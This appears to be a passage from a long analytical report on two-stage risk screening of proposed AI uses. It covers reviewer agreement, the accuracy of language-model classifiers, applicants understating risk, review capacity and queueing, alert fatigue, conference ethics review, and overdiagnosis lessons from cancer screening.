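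Chance-corrected figures can mislead too. The five experts in the TERE4AI study also scored 37 of the requirements the tool had written. Any two of them agreed 91% of the time on whether a requirement deserved a high score for correctness, yet alpha was −0.13 because almost every score was a 4 or a 5. An organisation whose reviewers clear nearly everything will have the same problem. It can learn more from the use cases that at least one reviewer flagged. In the example with 100 use cases, the reviewers agree on only five of the 15 flagged.

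Lawyers disagree as well. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training read each excerpt and scored, from 1 to 5, how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. Alpha was 0.65, though this question is harder than which class a system belongs to. One excerpt about credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s. Much of the disagreement came from one strict reader and one lenient one, and alpha rises to 0.79 without them. An organisation can therefore improve consistency by having all its reviewers score some of the same cases and showing them who is unusually strict or lenient.

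### How well language models classify

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Mistral model that could look up articles of the Act. For the high-risk class, the model's sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call *recall*, was 88%, and its positive predictive value, which they call *precision*, was 82%. The test had 339 scenarios, 86 of them high-risk, so the model found 76 of the 86 and wrongly labelled 17 of the other 253 as high-risk, a specificity of about 93%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be about 41% if only 5% of scenarios were high-risk.

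The same model recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios and put too many systems in the next class up. This error matters little if only high-risk systems go to review. A bigger limitation is that another language model wrote the scenarios to fit a class chosen in advance, and lawyers did not label them. Real proposals are messier because they aren't written to fit a class.

Larger models can closely match human experts when given the same documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts in Marino and colleagues' test, with a kappa of 0.86. But some models were much too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored compliance above the experts' median on 54% of the excerpts and below it on only 2%. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made it less accurate overall.

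A model may also classify a use as low risk when information is missing. For *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a language model and human experts classified 138 uses of AI and agreed on 90% of them. In the 14 disputed cases, the experts said they had too little information to decide, while the model chose "low risk". An intake screen should send such cases back to the team with a question. A model used in the screen therefore needs "not enough information" as a possible answer, and the organisation should check that the model uses it.

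The answer key may also be wrong. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight AI assistants 110 questions about the Act. The best assistant answered 90% fully correctly, and GPT-5.5 with a basic document search scored within a percentage point of that. The assistants most often failed the question of whether a system that organises or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The answer in the key was a clear "no", but the assistants generally answered "not necessarily".

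The assistants were arguably right, because the question doesn't rule out profiling, which would make the system high-risk anyway. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. An organisation that chose an assistant based on this question would favour one that ignored the important exception for profiling.

### Careless and self-interested answers

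In all of these tests, the people and models had little to gain from a wrong answer, but real applicants often benefit from one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to the companies that provide or use a system, and that its criteria are often abstract. A company can therefore choose the interpretation that suits it without saying anything false.

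There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The closest large dataset is from academic publishing. Authors who submit papers to EMNLP, a major conference on language technology, must complete a Responsible NLP Checklist about risks, data and methods. Jinnath and Zhao analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted in 2025 in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). The organisers published the checklists, and the people who completed them apparently knew they would be published.

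Many authors answered carelessly. They were supposed to explain each "no" to a detailed question, but about 45% of the explanations in the main track were empty or at most about ten words long. A short explanation can be good enough, so this figure somewhat overstates the problem. Contradictory answers are harder to excuse, and they appeared in 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%). In these, the authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a detailed one that depended on it. For example, they might deny using any data or software and then say they had documented it. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 6%, but its detailed count gives 15.5%. Errors in reading the forms can't explain the contradictions, because a manual check of 71 checklists found only three such errors.

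Jinnath and Zhao also report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. That is a harsh reading, since authors were asked only whether their paper discusses risks, and some papers may have few worth discussing. The references are more worrying. Authors who answer "yes" must cite the relevant section of their paper, but some cited a "Limitations" section that covered only technical shortcomings, not harm to people. One checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.

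This looks more like form-filling by rote than deception, because a careful liar would avoid contradictions. Earlier data show some signs of strategy. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often and some authors gave the same answer to every question. Better papers may simply warrant more "yes" answers, but an author who noticed the pattern would have a reason to tick "yes". On an AI intake form, people usually have a reason to answer "no", since that avoids a review.

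Evidence about real AI projects, such as some US agencies' removal of high-impact labels around the April 2026 deadline, is more ambiguous. Nobody seems to have counted how often teams split a project into parts that look harmless. When several systems feed into the same decision, an organisation can make splitting harder by treating them as one system, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do.

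It can also look for suspicious patterns in its scores. In Canada's scheme, a project with 62 mitigation points gets the full deduction from its risk score, while one with 61 gets none. If many projects had exactly 62 points and hardly any had 61, some teams would probably be aiming for the threshold. They might have added a real safeguard or just answered one question generously, so someone should check the evidence for the last few points.

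Understated risk is hard to notice from the flags alone. Suppose a fifth of the teams that the broad screen would flag soften their answers enough to avoid a flag, and that this share is the same for risky and non-risky projects. The screen then flags 292 use cases instead of 365, and 76 of them are risky instead of 95. Its sensitivity drops from 95% to 76%, but its positive predictive value stays at 26%. Reviewers would have less work and see the same share of justified flags, but the screen would miss 24 risky projects instead of five.

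### Comparing the remedies

**Evidence attached to answers** makes careless and dishonest answers easier to catch, but only if someone can check it quickly. The EMNLP checklist shows that a section number isn't enough. TERE4AI's format is better because it keeps a fact only if it finds a supporting quotation in the documentation, and it links the quotation to a file and line. Most of the experts judged all 15 facts it proposed for the two systems to be right.

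Requiring evidence for every answer would make a short form long, so teams should have to provide it only for answers that keep a project out of review. For example, a team that says a person reads every application could attach the written procedure and the number of applications each reader handles per hour. Jinnath and Zhao suggest banning empty explanations and setting a minimum word count. The ban is sensible, but with a minimum word count, teams would probably write longer explanations that are still empty.

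They also suggest disabling the detailed questions whenever the answer to the general question is "no". That would remove the contradictions but not the mistakes behind them. If a team wrongly says that it uses no personal data, a later question about customer records may reveal the error. The form should keep a few such questions even after a "no", and the team should have to resolve any conflicting answers.

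**An independent second reader** can catch misunderstandings that the team doesn't know it has. The reader should classify the project before seeing the team's answer, to avoid the problem with the German startup study. Reading all 635 use cases that the broad screen clears would take about 160 hours a year at 15 minutes each. Many organisations could spare that time, but a reader who has only the form will miss whatever the team left out. It makes more sense to use human readers only for answers that depend on a difficult term, such as "safety component", and for cases where other evidence conflicts with the form.

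**A model that reads the design documents** is cheap enough to use on every project. In the example where softened answers let through 24 risky use cases and 684 harmless ones, a model with the error rates from Davvetas and colleagues' test would flag about 21 of the risky ones and 46 of the harmless ones. Nearly a third of these extra flags would be correct, compared with the 3.8% needed to justify a review under the earlier illustrative costs. Even if the model found only two of the risky use cases, the extra reviews would just about be worth their cost.

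It might well find far fewer than 21, because the documents often lack the facts that matter. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues chose two systems whose documentation stated the deciding facts, and TERE4AI still could not fill in 38 of its 44 facts for one and 39 for the other. The team also writes the documents, and may use the same model to check how it will read them. An organisation should therefore let the model add flags but not remove them. It should also give the model material the team wrote for other purposes, such as the vendor contract, the technical specification and the sales pitch. A team that tells the intake office its tool only "organises" CVs may have told its managers that the tool will halve the time spent on hiring.

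**The penalty needed to deter false answers** depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a review would cost a team $20,000 in delay, as in the earlier example of four weeks at $5,000 a week. If the organisation checks 5% of cleared projects and always spots a false answer, a team that cared only about money would lie unless the penalty exceeded $380,000. If the chance of detection were 50%, a $20,000 penalty would be enough. Few organisations could impose the larger penalty on their own staff, so improving detection is more useful than raising the penalty.

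Penalties should also be limited to false statements of fact that the team's own documents contradict, and teams should be able to correct their answers without penalty if they do so before anyone asks. A fine for every misclassification would punish people who honestly misread the Act, and it might encourage them to hide mistakes they discover later. A fitting sanction for lying would be to send all of the team's proposals to full review for a year, which would take away what the team gained by lying.

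The best approach is probably to require evidence for the answers that keep a project out of review, have a model read every cleared project, and have a person read the cases where the model's result differs from the form's. In the example above, that person would read about 67 cases a year. These checks would miss any danger that appears in neither the form nor the documents, so the organisation would still need to audit some cleared systems after launch.

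## Staffing and running the second-stage review

A broad screen can lose its advantage over a narrow one if it flags more use cases than reviewers can handle. In the running example, the broad screen flags 365 use cases a year, 95 of them risky. Reviewers who catch 90% of the risky ones find 85.5, but if overload lowers that rate to 76%, they find about 72. The narrow screen flags 170 use cases, 80 of them risky, and reviewers have enough time to catch 90% of those, which is also 72.

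The narrow screen becomes the better choice well before that point, once the broad screen's reviewers catch fewer than about 83% of the risky use cases they see. With the earlier illustrative costs, the broad screen saved about $3.5 million a year more than the narrow one. For each percentage point of sensitivity its reviewers lose, they miss an average of 0.95 more risky use cases, which adds $475,000 in harm at $500,000 per case.

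### How long a flag waits

Reviewers need spare capacity because flags arrive unevenly. If flags arrive at random, one team reviews them in order and the time per review varies widely, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

Mean time from flag to decision = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews the team can complete in a year, and λ is the number of flags. The table assumes μ is 400.

| Flags a year | Capacity used | Mean time to a decision |
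|---|---|---|
| 170 (narrow screen) | 43% | 1.6 days |
| 365 (broad screen) | 91% | 10 days |
| 385 | 96% | 24 days |
| 394 | 98.5% | 61 days |
| More than 400 | Over 100% | Keeps rising |

An increase of only 8%, from 365 flags to 394, makes the mean time almost six times as long. Ordinary growth could cause that increase, since the broad screen would produce 394 flags from about 1,080 use cases. It would produce about 402 flags from 1,100 use cases, and the backlog would keep growing.

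These are long-run averages, and a backlog takes time to build up. A team that started with an empty queue and received 394 flags a year would take only about three weeks per flag at the end of the first year, so its early figures would understate the eventual delay. The formula also assumes that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took the same time, the averages would be about 6 days for 365 flags and 31 days for 394.

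Delays in second-stage review can cancel the benefit of a broad first screen. If each week of delay costs a project $5,000, as before, the broad screen's advantage over the narrow one shrinks from $3.5 million to about $1 million at a capacity of 400 reviews, and disappears below about 390. An organisation can calculate the capacity it needs from the average delay it is willing to accept. With 365 flags, keeping the average delay to one week requires capacity for about 417 reviews.

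Splitting the reviewers into specialist panels makes the wait longer. Two panels that each have half the staff and receive half the flags would take 21 days on average instead of 10, because one panel can sit idle while the other has a backlog. A shared queue is usually better, with specialists joining only the reviews that need them.

### When risky cases are rare

People who search for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with laboratory searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets appeared about half the time with searches in which they appeared much less often. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one, although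 they could tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were common.

In experiments, just making targets rarer has raised the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in this effect between novices and professionals such as radiologists. But small studies tended to report bigger effects than large ones, so the average reported effect may be too high.

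Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload. With these included, about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the normal workload were found by all six.

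Besides rarity, the two settings differed in the consequences of a false alarm. In the study session, a false alarm did not bring a healthy woman back for more tests, so the radiologists had less reason to avoid one. Their false-positive rate was higher there, 27% compared with 20%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, the result matches the laboratory findings closely enough to take seriously.

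AI reviewers have some protection because the intake screen removes most of the harmless cases. In the running example, 26% of the broad screen's flags are risky, compared with 47% of the narrow screen's. In most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected, targets appeared only 2% to 5% of the time. If the base rate were 1%, only about 3% of the broad screen's flags would be risky, which is within that range. This is another reason to use a narrower form when risky systems are rare.

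A particular danger can be rare even if risky use cases in general are not. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a large study of a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who sees privacy problems every week may similarly overlook a tool that could help someone make a poison.

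Reading a proposal differs from searching a picture, though, and people can also become stricter when problems are rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants acted as members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, the experimenters made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals. The others, who kept seeing the original mix, did not change.

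Feedback may explain why the two lines of research disagree. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When people sorted things into categories without feedback, they often became stricter instead. People who review AI systems rarely find out quickly whether they were right, so they may be more likely to start judging harmless projects to be risky than to start missing risky ones.

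If the reviewers' specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90, they would wrongly confirm 27 of the broad screen's harmless flags instead of 13.5. At $250,000 each, the additional mistakes would cost about $3.4 million, nearly all of the broad screen's advantage. Telling reviewers to be consistent may not help. In a simpler version of the experiment, where people judged whether dots were blue, their standards drifted even when Levari and colleagues warned them about it or paid them to resist. An organisation could check for drift by giving reviewers an old proposal again, with the names changed, and comparing the two decisions.

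### Known cases as a check on reviewers

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to check how many cancers radiologists miss. Airports already project images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags. Adding known targets may also help reviewers find more real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that students found more of the rare real targets when the experimenters mixed in 50 known ones. The benefit mostly applied to targets resembling the added ones, so fake privacy problems would probably not make people reviewing AI systems better at noticing a dangerous chemistry tool.

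Becker and colleagues list several simpler remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. A rule that every AI review must last at least two weeks could therefore slow projects without catching more of the risky ones.

Inserting a known case into AI review means creating a convincing fake project, which needs documents and perhaps engineers who can answer questions about it. Each case also takes up a review. Twenty a year would raise the broad screen's total from 365 reviews to 385 and the mean time to a decision from 10 days to 24. Even then, if reviewers caught 18 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from 70% to 97%, which is too wide to tell good reviewers (90%) from overloaded ones (76%). The method suits a quick first check of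 flags better, because an organisation can run many more test cases there.

### When most flags are false alarms

Clinicians often override hospital software's warnings about dangerous drug combinations, a well-known example of people dismissing alarms. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that clinicians override 80% of these alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which pooled 16 articles, puts the figure at 90%.

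Overriding a false alarm is the right decision, so a high override rate doesn't show that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Perfect reviewers would clear 270 of the broad AI screen's 365 flags, an override rate of 74%. To tell whether reviewers are paying attention, one has to know how many of their overrides were mistakes.

In the 23 articles that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, experts judged from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often, and found that 68% were appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers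 at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, which suggests that most of the alerts overstated the severity.

Better evidence of fatigue comes from comparing clinicians who receive different numbers of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference,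 and responses to newly introduced reminders did not fall over time.

The findings apply only partly to AI review. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who is doing something else and can dismiss it in seconds, whereas a second-stage reviewer's job is to examine the flag. The doctor is more like a busy executive who receives flags between meetings, which can happen when every "yes" on a form goes to senior leadership. The result about repeated alerts is probably the most useful. If a team has to screen its system again after each change, the reviewer should receive a note of what changed instead of another copy of the same flag.

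### Ethics review at AI conferences

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main AI research conferences, runs a two-stage screen much like AI intake. Technical reviewers can flag a paper for possible ethical problems, and ethics reviewers then examine it.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers that year. Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only three in common. Cohen's kappa for those figures is about 0.11, which means the committees agreed barely more than they would have by chance.

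The second stage was not very consistent either. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and aimed to have two examine each flagged paper, but of 264 flagged papers, 48 received only one ethics review and 14 received none. Where two reviewers examined a paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they disagreed in another 26%. Authors had used a checklist to point to the relevant passages, but ethics reviewers often had to read the whole paper, with little time to do it.

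*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that technical reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track. For 115 of these, the flag didn't name any category of concern, and the form gave reviewers no space to explain. Someone had to check all 115 by hand, and 103 of them, a quarter of all main-track flags, had no apparent ethical issue. Because of the other 12, an organisation shouldn't simply discard flags that name no category.

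A screen can find problems worth fixing even when most of its flags are wrong. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, 31 of 81 flagged papers had confirmed issues, a positive predictive value of 38%. Two of the issues were minor, 25 were serious, and four were so severe that the ethics chairs advised rejecting the papers or accepting them only with conditions.

For 2023, NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern. It also recruited 396 ethics reviewers and 76 emergency ones, compared with 128 in 2022. NeurIPS (2023) reports 502 flagged papers, which is about 1.3 per regular ethics reviewer, down from at least 3.3 the year before.

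Requiring an area of concern eliminated blank flags, but it is unclear whether it reduced false ones, because there is no count of how many 2023 flags the ethics reviewers confirmed. The share of main-track papers flagged fell only slightly, from 3.5% to 3.2%, although 22% of the 2022 flags had named no area. Some people who would have left the field blank may have picked a category instead. The share of flags that mentioned discrimination, bias or fairness rose from 13% to 31%. (The conference gives 34% because it divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total.)

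The conference's two accounts of 2022 also differ. Luccioni and colleagues count 419 flags in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in total. The 2023 account gives 362 and 112, or 474 in total, and labels them preliminary. If the datasets track had 112 flags and still only 31 confirmed issues, its positive predictive value would be 28% instead of 38%. An organisation that wants to learn from its own flags should define early what counts as a flag.

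The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language technology, had the same problem with unexplained flags even though its rules require a reason. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complain that a "huge majority" of flags came with a blank justification or something like "N/A". They list other common false flags, most of which have obvious counterparts in AI intake.

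| False flag at ACL | Counterpart in AI intake |
|---|---|
| The paper has no section on ethics | The team forgot to attach a document |
| The paper uses data or human annotators | The system uses some personal data |
| The topic is sensitive or high-stakes, such as medicine | A hospital will use the system, if only to book rooms |
| The flagger has already found a problem that the authors can fix | The privacy notice is missing, and the team can add one |

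Alikhani and Prabhakaran advise flaggers to look at what a project does and what precautions it takes, not just at its topic. This is good advice if the screen is meant to find projects where second-stage review would change a decision, but it would be bad advice for a screen that looks for a legal category, because precautions usually don't change the category.

### Flags that outrun the reviewers

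Labeling an AI use as high-impact does not guarantee a thorough second-stage review. US federal agencies had identified their high-impact uses as needing safeguards, but Brookings found gaps in the risk information for more than 85% of the deployed ones. These gaps arose after the screen had correctly flagged the uses, in the safeguards or at least in the records of them.

Staff shortages are a plausible cause, though the inventories can't prove it. Fewer than 3% of the technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 explicitly mention AI skills. It advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the Brookings analysis in April 2026. Contractors also helped build 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies say who did the work. Officials who review those systems may need information that only the contractor has, so the purchase contract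 should require the contractor to provide it.

Microsoft carried out about 450 Sensitive Uses reviews in the year to June 2026, or nearly nine a week. The label covers uses that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, according to the company's submission to the OECD. If each review took three days of one person's time, the reviews would occupy about six people full-time. The three days are a guess, and another organisation would need to time its own reviews to work out how many people it needs.

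### A desk check before full review

The easiest way to save reviewers time is to have someone look briefly at each flag first. ACL's ethics chairs do this before they assign a paper for full review. In AI intake, the person doing this check could clear a flag that was an obvious mistake, ask the team for a specific fix, or send the use case to full review. At 15 minutes each, checking the broad screen's 365 flags would take about 91 hours a year.

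Suppose the desk check clears 90 of the 270 false alarms. The reviewers then receive 275 use cases, and the mean time to a decision falls from 10 days to about three. The desk check will also make mistakes, and on its own a third stage can only lower overall sensitivity. If it wrongly clears two of the 95 risky use cases, the reviewers find 83.7 instead of 85.5. They would make up the loss if the time saved raised their sensitivity from 90% to 92%.

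Reviewer fatigue is most likely during the desk check, because the check is quick and most flags are harmless. The person doing it should therefore be able to clear only certain kinds of flag, such as one caused by a wrongly ticked box that the documents plainly contradict. Flags about death, serious injury or loss of liberty should always go to full review.

### Which cases go first

Reviewers who take cases in order of arrival treat a meeting-notes tool and a parole tool alike. An organisation can instead rank flags by the harm that a day of review is likely to prevent. Using the earlier symbols, that is:

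Priority = (p × s × L) ÷ days of review

If reviewers catch 90% of risky use cases, a flag with a 10% chance of being risky, a possible loss of $5 million and a two-day review has a priority of $225,000 a day. A flag with a 50% chance of being risky, a possible loss of $200,000 and a one-day review has a priority of $90,000 a day, so it should wait. The probabilities will be rough, but they should be good enough to rank cases this far apart.

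Reviewing the most severe flags first delays the others surprisingly little. If a fifth of the broad screen's flags get priority, their mean time to a decision falls from 10 days to about two, while the mean for the rest rises to just under 13. But ranking doesn't add capacity, so if there are more flags than reviewers can handle, the lowest-ranked ones may never be reviewed, and someone has to decide openly what happens to them.

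A first-stage score can also determine how many people examine a case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence for this, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

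| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists in the AI group had less to read but found a larger share of the cancers. The difference between the two groups in cancers found between screenings could easily be due to chance, but the results showed that the new method was not meaningfully worse by the trial's standard. This is strong evidence that using a score to redirect experts' effort can work without losing sensitivity.

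The trial can't show how much of the gain came from redirecting effort, because the AI also helped the radiologists read the images. Mammography also suits this method much better than AI intake does, because mammograms are similar to one another and follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that radiologists missed. An organisation with a few hundred varied proposals a year has no comparable way to check its scores. It should therefore copy the trial's caution as well as its method. In the trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, however low the AI's score.

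In the running example, suppose one reviewer catches 80% of risky use cases and two working independently catch 96% between them. One reviewer per flag would find 76 of the 95 risky use cases, and two would find about 91 but need 365 more readings. If a score put 70 of the 95 in the top 120 flags, the organisation could give only those 120 a second reviewer and find about 87, which is most of the gain for a third of the extra work. Two reviewers will also raise more false alarms than one, so they should discuss any case on which they disagree.

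### When a deadline passes

Reviews should have a deadline so that teams know when they will get an answer. Deciding what happens if the reviewers miss the deadline is harder.

Automatic approval is popular with teams, but it lets risky use cases launch without review when there are too few reviewers. If the broad screen's flags rose to 450 a year and capacity stayed at 400, at least 50 use cases a year would launch without review, and about 13 of them would be risky. Nobody would see a long queue, because each case would leave it at the deadline. A team might also delay answering reviewers' questions until the deadline passes, so time spent waiting for information should not count toward the deadline.

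The opposite rule, under which a project can't launch until someone has reviewed it, keeps risky systems out but makes the project team bear every delay. It also encourages people to avoid having their projects flagged, which may be one reason some US agencies removed high-impact labels around their April 2026 deadline.

It seems best to treat missed review deadlines differently depending on the possible harm. Use cases that could cause severe or irreversible harm should wait for the review, however long it takes. For the rest, if the review misses its deadline, a named executive should either extend it or sign a statement that the system may launch without review. The organisation should count these statements. If there are dozens a year, it needs more reviewers or a narrower screening form.

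### Who reviews and who decides

Teams should not choose their own reviewers, since some reviewers are much more lenient than others. NeurIPS dealt with this in 2022 by checking for conflicts of interest and then using an algorithm to assign papers without revealing who was involved. A company can't hide a project's identity from a reviewer who has to interview its engineers, but it can assign reviewers by rota or at random and exclude anyone whose pay or promotion depends on the launch.

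Offices that set their own standards reach different answers even within one department. Brookings gives an example from the Department of Homeland Security, where Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses were not high-impact when the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on uses where the output was not the sole basis for a decision. "Principal" and "sole" don't mean quite the same thing, but a central reviewer who saw both offices' cases would at least notice the difference and could ask for an explanation.

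Reviewers also need some power over the result. At NeurIPS they mostly give advice. In 2021 the conference accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, all of which eventually got in, and rejected one other paper on ethical grounds. In 2022 the ethics chairs gave written reasons for their recommendations on the four severe cases in the datasets track, but the track's chairs made the final decisions. An advisory role suits a conference that wants its ethics reviews to educate authors, but it is riskier in a company, where the person making the final decision may have promised the product to customers.

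Full independence can make reviewers too cautious. People will blame a reviewer for approving a system that later hurts someone, but rarely for holding up a harmless one for two months, so reviewers have good reason to ask for one more test. An organisation can limit this by requiring a written reason, tied to the target condition, for blocking a launch, and by letting a senior executive outside the product's line of management overrule reviewers in writing. It should also track how long reviews take and how often they change anything, so that it can detect both excessive caution and excessive leniency.

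## Limiting the harm done by flags and high-risk labels

Even careful, well-staffed reviewers can assign labels that do no good. A use case that would never have hurt anyone may still meet the definition of high-risk, and the label may then give its team months of extra work.

### False alarms and useless labels

In the running example, the broad screen flags 270 harmless use cases a year. Reviewers clear about 256 of them and wrongly confirm about 14. Every flag requires a review and causes some delay, and wrongly confirmed flags also lead to needless controls. Faster reviews shorten the delay, and more accurate reviews prevent some of the needless controls. If the reviewers' specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.99, they would wrongly confirm only about three of the 270.

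Better reviewing doesn't prevent overdiagnosis, in which reviewers correctly find that a use case has the target condition but the label brings no benefit. The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* distinguishes overdiagnosis from false positives in cancer screening. A false positive is a suspicious screening result that a biopsy then disproves. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer, confirmed by biopsy or surgery, that nobody would have diagnosed in the person's lifetime without screening.

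More sensitive reviewers may add to overdiagnosis. Suppose 30 of the 100 use cases with the target condition would never cause harm. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.90 would confirm about 26 of those 30, and reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.95 would confirm about 27.

The choice of target condition matters more. In the earlier invented figures, 150 use cases fell in a legal category, but only 40 of all 1,000 had serious residual risk. At least 110 of the legal labels could therefore do little except make sure teams carry out safeguards they had already planned. Some such labels are unavoidable in law. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's risk levels rest on an abstract assessment by legislators and the European Commission, who could not examine each system.

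### How medicine recognises overdiagnosis

Doctors can rarely tell whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed, because they treat most of the cancers they find. Overdiagnosis shows up only in population-wide figures.

The best-known case is thyroid cancer in South Korea. The country began a national cancer-screening programme in 1999, and many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) describes the results. Between 1993 and the time of that article, the rate of diagnosis rose 15-fold while the death rate stayed flat, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Nearly all the patients were treated, and about two-thirds had a radical thyroidectomy, after which they needed thyroid hormones for life. Of more than 15,000 patients who had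 surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

Differences between rich and poor Koreans support the same explanation. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, found that the richest fifth of adults were about twice as likely as the poorest fifth to have had a recent thyroid screening. In 2012 the diagnosis rate was 148 per 100,000 in the richest fifth and 85 in the poorest, yet the poorest fifth had the highest death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, richer people had fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths, so the extra thyroid cancers found among the rich seem to result from extra scans.

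In *Epidemiologic Signatures in Cancer* (2019), Welch, Kramer and Black looked for such patterns in 40 years of American data. Lung cancer diagnoses and deaths rose and fell together, about three decades after smoking did. For thyroid cancer, kidney cancer and melanoma, diagnoses rose while deaths stayed stable, which suggests overdiagnosis. Better treatment could in principle have offset a real rise in disease, but Welch and colleagues think it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to do so every year. The number of patients whose cancer had already spread when doctors first found it also stayed fairly stable, which suggests that dangerous cancers had not become more common.

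Overdiagnosis from mammography is less dramatic and harder to measure. Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, used the records of 35,986 women, who had 82,677 mammograms and 718 breast cancers. They fitted a statistical model of how cancers begin, grow and become detectable, then combined it with the risk of dying from other causes. They estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening women every two years from age 50 to 74 are overdiagnosed (95% range 9.4% to 26.5%).

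Cancers that would never have progressed account for 6.1 percentage points of the 15.4% overdiagnosis rate. The other 9.3 points are cancers that would have progressed, but in women who would have died of another cause before noticing any symptoms. The second group grows with age, so overdiagnosis rises from 11.5% at the first screen at 50 to 23.6% at the last screen at 74.

A simpler method compares screened women with unscreened ones. I.M. Matters' *Breast cancer overdiagnosis common among older women* (2023) reports a study that found 4.9 breast cancers per 100 screened women aged 75 to 84, and 2.6 per 100 unscreened women. The difference of 2.3 is 47% of the cancers in the screened group. Ryser and colleagues warn that this method usually inflates estimates because the two groups are seldom comparable. Still, some of the gap between 15% and 47% must reflect the women's ages.

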